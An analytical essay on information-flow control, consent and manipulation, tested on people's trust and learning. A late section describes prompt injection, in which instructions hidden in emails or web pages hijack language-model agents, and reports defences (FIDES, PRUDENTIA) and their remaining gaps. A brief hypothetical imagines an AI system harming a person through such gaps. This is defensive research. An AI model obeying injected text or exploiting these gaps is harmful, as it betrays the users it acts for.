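Datta and colleagues argue that even with electronic records, controlling access in advance is not enough, because whether a disclosure complies with a policy may depend on its purpose, on what someone believed or on something that happens later. They therefore developed ways to audit disclosures afterwards. One algorithm checks a log as far as it can, then lists the conditions that need more information or a human decision. Another learns from earlier audits how often human auditors should check each type of disclosure. In the consulting room, the doctor's promise and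 the prospect of being caught if he breaks it have to take the place of the label.

He could also misuse the diagnosis without telling anyone, for example to pick volunteers for a drug trial. Nissenbaum reports that Datta has urged her to add "use" to her five parameters, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Her reason is that one company can obtain another's data by buying that company, even where the rules would prohibit a transfer between them.

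### When harmless facts add up

Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest reveals that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. At a party, a man greets the priest and says he was the first person whose confession the priest heard. A guest who has heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer.

The man meant to reveal only that he had been the first to confess, and he did not exceed that permission. His remark would satisfy gradual release, because the guest learned something new only when the man declassified something. The censor in *Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows* might have stopped him, since it combines what each transfer would reveal with what the partner already knows. But the man could not make that check himself, because he did not know what the priest had said. People can control what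 they say much better than what their listeners will infer from it, which seems a serious limit on any permission that consists of a list of facts.

Some privacy scholars fear that artificial intelligence could infer "everything from everything", which would make it pointless to protect some categories of data and not others. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reply that such claims often depend on fitting complicated traits to data that represents them badly or is irrelevant to them. But they accept that inference undermines rules based only on the type of data, and recommend also considering who shares it and for what purpose. A declassification permission that specified only what may be released would have the same weakness.

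Another response is to limit how much each answer reveals. *PIMENTO* (2026), a framework for searching private text, uses contextual integrity to decide whether a flow is appropriate and differential privacy to limit what that flow reveals about any individual. Differential privacy adds a carefully chosen amount of random noise to answers, which a patient can imitate only roughly, by being vague.

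### Secrets that also belong to relatives

The patient's diagnosis is also information about her sister. Suppose that one person in 2,000 has the disorder and that each child of an affected parent has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it. If the patient inherited it from a parent, then once she tells her doctor, he should raise his estimate of her sister's chance of having it from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 2, although the sister has disclosed nothing.

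Definitions based only on which secrets remain possible miss this change. At first there are four possibilities, because each sister either has the disorder or does not. The patient's disclosure leaves two, and the sister has the disorder in one but not the other, so the doctor has ruled out nothing about her.

Identical twins raise a different problem because they must have the same result. If delimited release compares only combinations of results that can occur, permission to publish the patient's result also covers her twin's, much as permission to release a scrambled record also covered the record itself. A clinic could then send the twin's result to the licence office. If the definition also compares impossible combinations, in which the twins' results differ, it forbids this disclosure, but it also treats the twin's result as secret even after the patient has told everyone her own.

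Ownership does not settle who should control a disclosure. *Decentralized Delimited Release* notes that the decision to release data may be simple with one principal but is more complicated with many. If the sister is a joint owner of the diagnosis, she can stop the patient from telling her own doctor why she faints, but without ownership the sister has no say in a disclosure that could affect her insurance.

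Contextual integrity works somewhat better here, because a norm could treat both sisters as subjects. The norm could allow the patient to tell anyone treating her, but require her sister's consent before an insurer finds out. Labels could do something similar if the patient owned her diagnosis and her sister owned any conclusion about herself. The clinic's software could attach the sister's label to a risk it calculated for her, but nobody could label the same estimate in the doctor's mind.

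## Can a person's learning be modelled as endorsement?

When the patient's doctor advises her to halve her dose, she hears the advice and then relies on it as true by cutting her tablets in half. If the fainting stops, she may also come to trust the doctor on other subjects, or to care more about her health than she used to. Written as a program, this might be:

```
heard := advice
dose := endorse(heard)
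advisers := advisers + endorse(doctor)
```

Hearing the advice needs no endorsement, because untrusted data may flow freely to an untrusted variable. The same is true in Critch's theory, because the advice reaches her through the passive boundary. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives one example of a decision rule that updates the system's probabilities based on its perceptions, stores the result in the viscera and then picks an action. Under such a rule, even learning from a fraud is normal operation. Endorsement adds conditions when a message starts to determine what she does, whom she trusts or what she values.

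The distinction between hearing something and relying on it fits much of ordinary life. A historian can know a propaganda speech by heart without believing it. But someone who hears a slogan often enough may start to believe it without ever having decided to. Under the model, this would be a violation, because a trusted belief changed without an endorsement. That seems right for slogans, but harmless learning of the same kind, such as picking up an accent, would also be a violation.

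### A proof, a sealed letter and a sales pitch

Suppose a teacher gives a pupil a proof that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 does. The pupil checks it:

```
copy := endorse(proof)
if every_step_follows(copy) then theorems := theorems + claim(copy)
```

The endorsement is transparent because the teacher can read the proof. It is also robust because the pupil decided before reading the proof that she would check it. The teacher still influences which theorem she learns, but cannot make her accept a false one if her checking is sound.

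Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld distinguish two meanings of integrity in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, and the pupil's list of theorems has only one of them. Integrity through information flow is noninterference, which the list lacks because it depends on her teacher. Integrity through invariance requires some condition to stay true, and "everything on this list has a proof" does stay true. The second meaning suits learning much better, because nobody could teach her anything if no outsider could affect her list.

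A check of this kind also makes transparency unnecessary, because a proof supports its conclusion whoever delivers it. If a messenger copied out the proof in a script he cannot read, the rule would reject it as his word, though the proof would be just as good. A password guess is different, because it is evidence about the guesser only if he came up with it himself.

The sealed letter from the doctor is different, because the patient cannot check the dose by reading it. Cecchetti and colleagues use the term "opaque write" for data that someone could have written but cannot read. A courier who carries sealed letters for two patients could swap them without knowing either dose, and each patient would then take the other's dose.

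Write P for the patient, D for the doctor and C for the courier, and let ∨ mean "or". The endorsement rule then gives different results depending on whose word she takes the letter to be:

| How she treats the message | Who can read it | What the rule requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sealed letter, as the courier's word | P or D | C← ⊑ (P∨D)← | rejected |
| sealed letter, as the doctor's word | P or D | D← ⊑ (P∨D)← | accepted |
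| postcard, as the courier's word | P, D or C | C← ⊑ (P∨D∨C)← | accepted |

If the sealed letter is signed, she can treat it as the doctor's word. The postcard passes because the courier can read it, even if he knows nothing about blood pressure.

Now suppose a salesman offers her a bedside heart monitor. He knows that her father died in his sleep and that she is afraid of dying the same way. He tells her that people with her disorder often die at night, and she believes him and buys the monitor. This endorsement is transparent too, because he can read both his pitch and the fear he based it on.

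The newer definition, transparent endorsement, does not help much. Kanniwadi and Myers's incurious attacker reads nothing while the program runs but still starts with whatever information is already public. A conversation with a salesman who arrives with a file on her fears therefore satisfies transparent endorsement. If he instead discovers the fear by watching her face during the conversation, an incurious attacker could not match him, so the conversation fails transparent endorsement but can still satisfy nonmalleable information flow. The same is true of a conversation with a doctor who asks about her symptoms and adapts his advice.

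Transparency can even favour the better-informed manipulator. Suppose an advertiser writes ten pitches, and a platform with records of the patient's fears shows her the one most likely to scare her. If she takes the pitch as the advertiser's word, the endorsement fails, because the choice of pitch depends on records he cannot read. If he buys the records, the endorsement passes. The condition only stops people from using information they don't have, so it doesn't stop targeted manipulation, which relies on information the manipulator has.

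Robust endorsement comes closer to the problem, because her decision to believe the salesman may have depended on his own words:

```
if frightening(pitch) then belief := endorse(pitch)
```

But an accurate warning from her doctor could work in the same way. She could first endorse a copy of the pitch and test the copy, as the pupil did, but then the result would depend on the test. Checking a proof is a good test because false claims fail it, while fear is a bad one because a salesman can frighten her whether or not his claim is true. This seems to be the main difference between the teacher and the salesman, and neither condition on endorsement captures it, since neither refers to truth.

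### Learning whom to trust

Most of what people believe they cannot check like a proof, so they have to learn whom to trust. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021), in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, describe FLAC, a programming language whose programs can add new trust as they run. In simplified form, the patient's decision to trust a specialist would be:

```
assume (specialist speaks for patient) in
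    dose := specialist_advice
```

Anyone can write the statement in brackets, but the program may act on it only if everything that influenced the decision has at least the integrity of the person whose security is at stake. In this case, only influences that the patient already trusts, such as a recommendation from her own doctor, may lead her to trust the specialist. The new trust covers only the code that follows `in`, so she need not trust the specialist about anything else.

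Arden and colleagues also use the language to model bearer credentials, which give authority to whoever holds them. Their example is the token that a website stores in a user's browser after she logs in. In much the same way, patients trust whoever wears a hospital badge, even if the wearer stole it. Systems limit the damage from theft by attaching conditions to a credential, such as an expiry date.

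The rule for new trust leads to a regress. If T₀ is the set of sources that a person trusts at the start, and each later set Tᵢ₊₁ adds to Tᵢ the sources that its members vouch for, then an empty T₀ makes every later set empty. The patient trusts the specialist because of her doctor, and perhaps trusts her doctor because of her mother. But she did not come to trust her mother on the advice of someone she already trusted, or at least such a chain of advice cannot go back forever. Putting her own judgment into T₀ doesn't remove the difficulty, because other people taught her much of how to judge.

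One reply is to take some starting trust as given. FLAC does this, since its rules govern additions to an existing set of trust relationships. A model of a person could likewise take the trust she formed in her upbringing as given and apply the rule only from adulthood. The drawback is that the results are only as good as that starting trust. Someone who grew up in a sect and trusts only its leader could follow the rule all her life while the leader chose every new source for her.

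Another reply relies on checks that a person can make without trusting the source. Proofs are the clearest case, but a stranger's tide forecasts also qualify, because anyone can compare them with the sea. A successful check supports the claim she tested. It supports the stranger's next claim only if his motives and competence stay the same, and a swindler might forecast twenty tides correctly so that she will believe him about an investment. She may also have learned the method of checking from someone she had no reason to trust.

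She could also look for agreement. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, analyse a code that sends each bit three times over a noisy line and lets the receiver take the majority. If each copy arrives correctly with probability p, the majority is correct with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three witnesses are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97.2% of the time. If two of them are only repeating what the third told them, the majority will still be right 90% of the time.

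Agreement can even teach her which sources are reliable. Suppose each of two strangers is equally likely to be someone who is always right or someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each is then right with probability 0.75, and they agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If one of them is always right, the chance that the other agrees is 0.75. After hearing them agree, she should therefore raise her probability that a given stranger is reliable from 0.5 to

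(0.5 × 0.75) / 0.625 = 0.6.

She has learned something about whom to trust from people she did not yet trust. This does not eliminate the regress, because she had to assume that the strangers answer independently and are not systematically wrong. But these assumptions are weaker than complete trust in anyone.

### Trust by degrees

The calculation about the two strangers is an example of Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of a claim according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 20% chance that her dose is too high. Her doctor would tell her it was too high 90% of the time if it were, and 10% of the time if it were not. If he tells her so, the odds are multiplied by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4, or a probability of about 69%. If a second doctor independently reached the same view, the probability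 would rise to about 95%. The salesman would praise his monitor whether or not she needed one, so his praise should multiply the odds by one and leave her opinion unchanged.

Integrity labels cannot represent how evidence accumulates. With these labels, a conclusion drawn from two half-trusted reports is no more trusted than either report. Labels can require two doctors to vouch for something before a program uses it, but they do not record how much the second doctor adds to the evidence.

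The weakness of the Bayesian approach is that it depends on her estimates of how reliable her sources are, which a persuader can manipulate. Suppose she gives a remedy a 1% chance of working, then reads ten favourable reviews, treating each as independent and as doubling the odds. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 91%, even if the seller wrote all ten reviews. A rule that anonymous reviews may not affect her medical decisions would have protected her however many he wrote. It therefore seems sensible to use labels to decide which sources may influence a question at all, and probabilities to weigh those sources. An all-or-nothing step remains in any case, because she must decide whether she is confident enough to halve the dose.

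Clarkson and Schneider treat integrity as a matter of degree and measure two kinds of damage to it. Contamination is the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output, and is the counterpart of a leak of secrets. They define it as the mutual information between the untrusted inputs and the trusted output for someone who already knows the trusted inputs. Suppression is the amount of information that the output should have conveyed but lost.

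Suppose the patient tries to recall whether she took her tablet this morning. Let `t` be her own memory, `u` what her husband says and `n` random confusion, each a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She ought to end the day still knowing `t`. Clarkson and Schneider's examples then correspond to three things that might happen:

| What she ends up with | As a program | Contamination | Suppression |
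|---|---|---|---|
| both accounts, kept separate | `(t, u)` | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| a muddled memory of her own | `t XOR n` | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| only whether the two accounts differed | `t XOR u` | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Her husband's account contaminates her memory even when she keeps the two apart and loses nothing. Any learning from other people involves some contamination, so a limit of zero would forbid all such learning. Suppression looks like a better sign of harm, because it measures what she has lost through the influence.

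Suppression has a serious flaw as a measure of manipulation, though. Clarkson and Schneider count no loss when a program scrambles its output in a known way, because anyone who knows the method can undo it. If a persuader led someone to believe the opposite of the truth on every yes-or-no question, she would therefore score 0 bits, because an observer could recover the truth by reversing her answers. Measuring suppression also requires specifying the correct output, so somebody would have to specify what a person ought to believe.

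### When the lesson changes the learner

Endorsement assumes that the person who authorizes an influence stays the same while it takes effect, but learning can change that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if the person who has it learns what it is like, which she could not have known beforehand, and her core preferences or goals also change. Paul's main example is becoming a parent.

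The first of these changes exposes a gap in transparent endorsement, which does not require people to be able to read what they endorse. A friend with children may know exactly what she is recommending, but a listener who accepts the recommendation cannot fully know what it involves.

Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can fill the gap. One argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. Their reports seem to make it rational to look. Paul replies that a person making this kind of personal choice should rely on values she has assigned for herself. Sarah Moss objects that the reports may come from people unlike the listener. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who may decline one does not know that her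 own chance is 50%.

The change in preferences is harder to handle, because it can affect every later endorsement. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if that happens. On Critch's theory, he might be right. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes a system's survival as the continuation of its particular way of making decisions, so whether he survives depends on which rule one uses to describe him. A rule like "give to the peasants" would stop describing him once he lost his ideals, but a more general rule, such as "do what seems best on the evidence", might describe him throughout.

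Asking people does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports studies in which people treated moral character and personality as the most central parts of the self, but also judged a change to be more drastic if it was negative or unwanted. If a change seems to create a new person partly because people dislike it, the idea of a new person cannot independently explain which changes are unwelcome.

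### Approval before and after

A natural test is to ask the learner whether she approves. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed this kind of test for "nudges", which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that a nudge passes if the person would welcome it afterwards, given all the evidence, enough time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought. She has to be glad that someone nudged her, not only glad of the choice, because she may prefer to make her own mistakes.

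Paul and Sunstein pointed out that this test fails when the nudge changes the person's values. In Pettigrew's example, someone who would rather remain childless knows that adopting a child would probably reverse that preference. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it afterwards, but only because the nudge had changed what he wanted. Approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence in favour of any influence that can produce that approval, such as a cult that teaches its converts to be grateful.

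This can go wrong even if nobody is manipulating her. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, and if she waits three months the risk will be gone. Once she loved her child, she would not wish she had had a different one, so she would be glad she had not waited, but that is clearly a poor reason not to wait. Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test may give no single answer, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

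Requiring approval both before and after deals with the adoption and with Deborah, who would not approve beforehand. It still fails in a case from Pettigrew's blog post *Nudging for Changing Selves*. Someone slightly prefers parenthood to a childless life and values both highly. If she became a parent, she would value parenthood much less, and a childless life less still. With made-up numbers, her values might be:

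| | Parenthood | A childless life |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 9 |
| Later, if she becomes a parent | 3 | 2 |
| Later, if she does not | 10 | 9 |

She prefers parenthood at every point, so she would approve of the nudge both before and after it. But it would move her from a life she could have kept valuing at 9 to one she would value at 3.

In outline, Pettigrew proposes combining the values that a person's past, present and future selves would give to the life they are in. If her present and future selves get equal weight, parenthood scores (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 and a childless life scores 9, so the nudge would be wrong. Parenthood scores higher only if her present self gets more than six-sevenths of the weight. Paul objects that the proposal treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she has to balance. The proposal also assumes that a 3 means the same to both selves,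 which is doubtful when the way she values things has changed.

### Legitimate changes of value

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann looks at how a change in values came about instead of who approves of it. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, and compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's unclear, and suggests that the cases differ in how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

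Endorsement has trouble expressing this difference. Daniel's weeks of listening might be written as:

```
while wants_more(values) do
    values := endorse(lesson)
```

Each lesson changes `values`, which then determine whether he takes another. If earlier lessons count as outside influence, his later endorsements are not robust. If they count as trusted because he endorsed them, his loop passes, but so does Elsa's once she has endorsed the cult's first lesson. Ammann's criterion is instead whether the learner could still have left the loop at each stage. Applying it to Elsa requires knowing what would have happened if she had tried to leave after the first week, or the tenth.

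One safeguard would be to give another person a say. If Parfit's Russian had made his wife's agreement necessary for any later change to his plans, his older self could not have abandoned those plans on his own. In the language of labels, the change would need both of their voices. But this safeguard could also hold someone to old plans after their values had changed for good reasons, and Ammann counts preventing legitimate change as a harm in its own right.

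Being able to stop is not always essential either. One reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway, and argued that such a change could be acceptable if both the present person and a better-informed future self would endorse it. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that there is only one such future self, or that anyone could know what it would accept. Parenthood is such a change, since nobody can try it for a month and then return to being childless. Approval beforehand should probably matter more the harder a change is to reverse, so Daniel needs hardly any before his first concert, because he can walk out of it.

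## Does the boundary still matter if most crossings are authorized?

Anyone who talks, listens and takes advice has information crossing her boundary for most of her waking life, much of it welcome. A critic who commented on Lakin's post about agent membranes thought this undermined the whole idea, and expected any definition of a membrane to fail in one of two ways. If the membrane is small, it is easy to think of ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing it. Claiming a very large membrane would avoid this, but other people would have to pierce it all the time, and many people's membranes would overlap. The critic's deliberately absurd example was a person who claims an entire US state. Whether a crossing was acceptable would then depend on what the owner could be presumed to accept, which is a theory of implied consent that doesn't need the membrane.

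Another commenter replied that the critic had asserted this about every possible membrane without proving it. That is true, but noninterference already has the second fault even though it claims no territory, because a single remark to a doctor violates it.

### What a list of crossings adds to consent

A boundary can still be useful when most crossings are authorized, because it limits the places someone has to watch, much as the walls of a house let a householder watch only the door. With downgrading, a program may run one `declassify` statement a million times, but a reviewer has to read it only once. Kanniwadi and Myers proved a strong version of this, in which an attacker can gain only what he could have gained at the marked downgrades. Implied consent doesn't identify places to watch, so someone would have to judge the crossings one at a time.

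The reply works only if the list of downgrades is complete and short enough to read. A program with a downgrade on every line could satisfy the theorem and still be as hard to review as a program with no labels. The length of the list depends on how many downgrades useful programs need, which is an empirical question.

### Fourteen releases in a game of poker

Askarov and Sabelfeld wrote a program that lets two people play poker online without a dealer they both trust. At about 4,500 lines, it was in 2005 the largest program anyone had written in a language with security labels. It needed 14 declassifications, or about one for every 320 lines:

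| What the program releases | Number | Why the release is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| a public key and a public setting, stored together with secret ones | 2 | they were never secret |
| signatures and encrypted values | 8 | nobody can read the secrets in them, if the cryptography is sound |
| whether drawing a card succeeded | 1 | it hides the details of any error |
| a player's secret key and secret shuffle | 3 | the game is over, and the players check each other for cheating |

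Reviewing the program's secrecy then came down to justifying these 14 lines. The last three required the game to be over, a condition that the language, Jif, could not express. Askarov and Sabelfeld added a switch that flips once, when the program releases the keys, and makes any later attempt to keep playing fail with an error. They also found unintended leaks when converting the program from ordinary Java. For example, an error in a secret calculation revealed to the rest of the program what had gone wrong, although they saw no obvious way to exploit this.

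The list was less reliable as a complete record. Jif relies on short descriptions of existing Java functions, and its description of a standard copying function omitted the fact that the function alters memory. A program could therefore copy secrets into a public array without declassifying anything, and Jif would accept it. Askarov and Sabelfeld also describe a way to label the function that generates keys so that releasing the public key needs no declassification. They acknowledge that the flow still happens but Jif can't detect it. A low count of declassifications can therefore mean that a program releases little or that its programmer has hidden some releases. The poker program did not track integrity, so it provides no count of endorsements.

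### What auditors found in phone apps

Kanniwadi and Myers cite one study as evidence that people can find vulnerabilities by auditing downgrades. In *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* (2014), Ernst, Just and colleagues asked developers of Android apps to submit labelled source code and a list of permitted flows, such as from the camera to the screen. The lists averaged six lines. A checker rejects any app with an unlisted flow, and a human auditor judges the list and every declassification.

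One of their examples shows what a list of flows adds to consent. A game had permission to read stored photos, which it displayed during play, and to use the internet, so that it could post high scores. Both requests were reasonable, but Android let an app combine its permissions in any way, and the game uploaded the photos. Nineteen of the malicious apps in the study worked this way. Under a theory of implied consent, we could also condemn the upload, but only after somebody had noticed it, whereas the list of flows reveals it before anyone installs the game.

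The malicious apps came from five companies that the study's sponsor, the US defence research agency DARPA, had hired to get past the checker. They wrote 72 apps, 57 of them malicious. The checker caught 96% of the malicious apps that misused information and 82% of all the malicious ones. Two got through by sending unencrypted data where only encrypted data should have gone, a condition the lists could not express. A separate team of four doctoral students looked for malware in some of the same apps with other tools. On one batch they took 9.5 hours per app and judged 60% correctly, while Ernst and colleagues took 42 minutes and judged 80% correctly. On a later batch the accuracy gap narrowed to 63% against 75%. The comparison probably overstates the checker's advantage, because the people using it had built it.

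Two graduate students who had never used the checker then audited 11 apps totaling 9,437 lines. They found 27 declassifications to review, about one for every 350 lines, which is close to the rate in the poker program. They rejected one justification, and the developer corrected it. Most of their work was reviewing 213 places where an app branched on sensitive data, because the checker leaves implicit flows to human judgment. In total, they had 240 places to review, or one for every 39 lines. The whole audit took about four and a half hours.

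One of the 11 apps was malicious, and the auditors rejected it within five minutes. It contained no declassifications and no sensitive branches, so they must have identified it from its list of flows. In this system, developers used declassifications mainly where the checker was too strict, and used the list of flows to state the releases they wanted. Saying in advance what may cross the boundary seems to have helped the auditors at least as much as marking the exceptions.

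### A program that reads ordinary language

Poker hands and phone permissions come in fixed formats, but people take in sentences, any of which might change what they do next. Software agents built on language models are similarly exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads during a task.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that labels everything it reads. It puts untrusted text into variables that its planning model can pass on without reading. If the next step depends on the text, the planner can query a second, isolated model and restrict the answer to a narrow type, such as yes or no. The answer to "do these emails ask for a meeting?" carries at most one bit, and a policy may treat it as trusted enough to act on. *Preventing Prompt Injection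 with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a similar design, in which types such as whole numbers, decimals and yes-or-no values may pass from the model that reads to the model that acts. A person could similarly ask a friend to read a hostile letter and say only whether it needs a reply, though the friend's answer could still be wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The percentages below are for tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

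| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| ordinary agent, with labels and checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with labels and checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost nearly half of the ordinary agent's usefulness in banking and messaging. Some of this loss was intended, because several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Other failures occurred because the model mishandled the variables, and switching to a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

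The zero means only that no forbidden crossing took place, and an attacker could still do harm through a permitted one. Costa and colleagues left out cases where the policy permitted what the attacker wanted, or where the attack changed some text without changing the agent's actions. The version they tested also did not enforce narrow types, because most of the tasks did not need them, so the result shows that labels and checks work but not how safe a yes-or-no endorsement is. FIDES also does not stop an observer from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of actions. Garby and colleagues point out that its guarantee is weakest where data can serve as instructions, because an attacker can then leak a lot through those choices.

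A later system gives a more direct answer to the implied-consent critic, because its designers counted how often an agent had to ask for permission. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. Its planner knows the security rules and can ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and need not approve ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, with the model o3-mini, the number of requests to the user over all completed tasks was:

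| When the agent asks | Requests |
|---|---|
| before every action with consequences | 48 |
| only when the labels show a possible violation | 32 |
| the same, with FIDES's closed variables | 19 |
| the same, with PRUDENTIA's planning and endorsements | about 17 |

Fewer requests may also lead users to answer each one more carefully, because people who are constantly interrupted by software begin to approve things without reading them. Here the boundary determines when to ask for consent, which consent cannot do by itself. No people took part in producing the figures, though. Kolluri and colleagues assumed an ideal user who would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. A real user might endorse the email without noticing an eleventh job that an attacker had added.

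On another test, WASP, attackers diverted an ordinary web-browsing agent in 15% to 61% of attempts, depending on the model and the website. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, and it never had to ask for approval. But the tasks, such as upvoting a post, did not require it to read untrusted text, so it had nothing to endorse.

Kolluri and colleagues decided against a matching command for declassification. They argue that whether to release private information depends so much on the situation that the user should approve each release separately. The critic has a point about these crossings, because a standing rule cannot replace someone's judgment of each case.

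### A person has no source code

An auditor can search a program for the word `endorse`, but a person has no such marker. Kanniwadi and Myers define nonmalleable information flow purely by how a system behaves, so one could at least state the condition for a person. But such a definition doesn't tell an auditor where to look, and the audits were manageable because the places to look were marked.

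FIDES suggests a reply, because it doesn't look inside its language model either. It assumes that any of the model's output may depend on all of its input, and it controls what goes in and which actions come out. Institutions sometimes treat people in a comparable way. A bank might make customers wait a day before a large payment to a new account, then ask them to confirm it. That confirmation is an endorsement at a known point, and an auditor can examine it without knowing what the customer was thinking. Prescriptions and signed consent forms could serve the same purpose.

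The reply works for actions that have to go through such a procedure, but not for beliefs and values. FIDES can begin each task with a clean history and leave an email unopened, but a person has been listening to untrusted sources since childhood and cannot hear a sentence without taking it in. Under FIDES's cautious rule, everything she now does would count as untrusted. Someone could imitate FIDES more closely by controlling what she reads and vetoing what she does, but he would threaten her more than most of the influences he kept out. When a person is persuaded of something or comes to love jazz, there seems to be no list of crossings that anyone could inspect.

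### Surgery and food

Declassification and endorsement can arguably cover a meal or an operation, even though the person cares about its effect on her body and the information that crosses with it seems irrelevant. On this view, a downgrade applies to the decision to allow the crossing, not to the physical act. When FIDES evaluates a bank transfer, it checks who influenced the decision to send the money, although the transfer matters because of what happens to the money. A surgical plan is likewise information that a patient can endorse.

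This accounts for authorization but not for the physical result. Suppose a kitchen is equally likely to use plain or iodized salt, and equally likely to serve a clean or a contaminated meal, and the diner can't detect either difference. If both differences affect her body, each adds one bit to infiltration, though only contamination might put her in hospital. Food and surgery are also useful because they change the body, whereas an endorsement changes only a label. The objection therefore holds on this point, because deciding whether a meal is safe requires facts about bacteria and toxins that can't be read from labels or bit counts.

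### Harm without a crossing

Another commenter on Lakin's post describes a way to hurt Steve without touching his boundary. Bob, who once knew Steve well and wants to harm him, creates minds that Steve would care about, makes them suffer and never tells him. Nothing enters or leaves Steve, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero and there is no downgrade to audit. The commenter is mainly worried about a clever AI system that wants to hurt Steve, because it might find other gaps even if people closed every one they knew of.

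Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Ten of the 57 malicious apps that Ernst and colleagues studied did harm without any forbidden flow. One was a backup program that swapped digits in the user's phone numbers. Ernst and colleagues left such apps to other tools, and a defender of boundaries can likewise say that boundaries guard against one kind of harm and other protections must handle the rest. The defender can also reply that the minds Bob creates presumably have boundaries of their own, so a rule that protects everyone might forbid what he does to them. Bob's actions would still not count as a wrong to Steve, though some people would deny that Steve is wronged if he never finds out.

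Extending Steve's boundary to everything he cares about would lead to contradictions, because someone else may care just as much about the same historic monument and want something different done with it. In a later essay, the commenter proposes a narrower extension for a world with a powerful AI system that takes its goals from billions of people. Steve's boundary would include deciding which preferences about him the system adopts. Everyone could have this protection at once, because it covers preferences about a person and not outcomes in the world. The commenter considers it necessary but far from sufficient, and offers no formal definition. In terms of labels, any goal that referred to Steve would need his voice. Giving him this say in another agent's decisions might prevent the system from adopting a goal of hurting him, but it goes well beyond controlling what crosses into or out of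 Steve.

None of these replies covers harm by neglect. A neighbour who watches Steve drown without helping puts nothing into him and takes nothing out.
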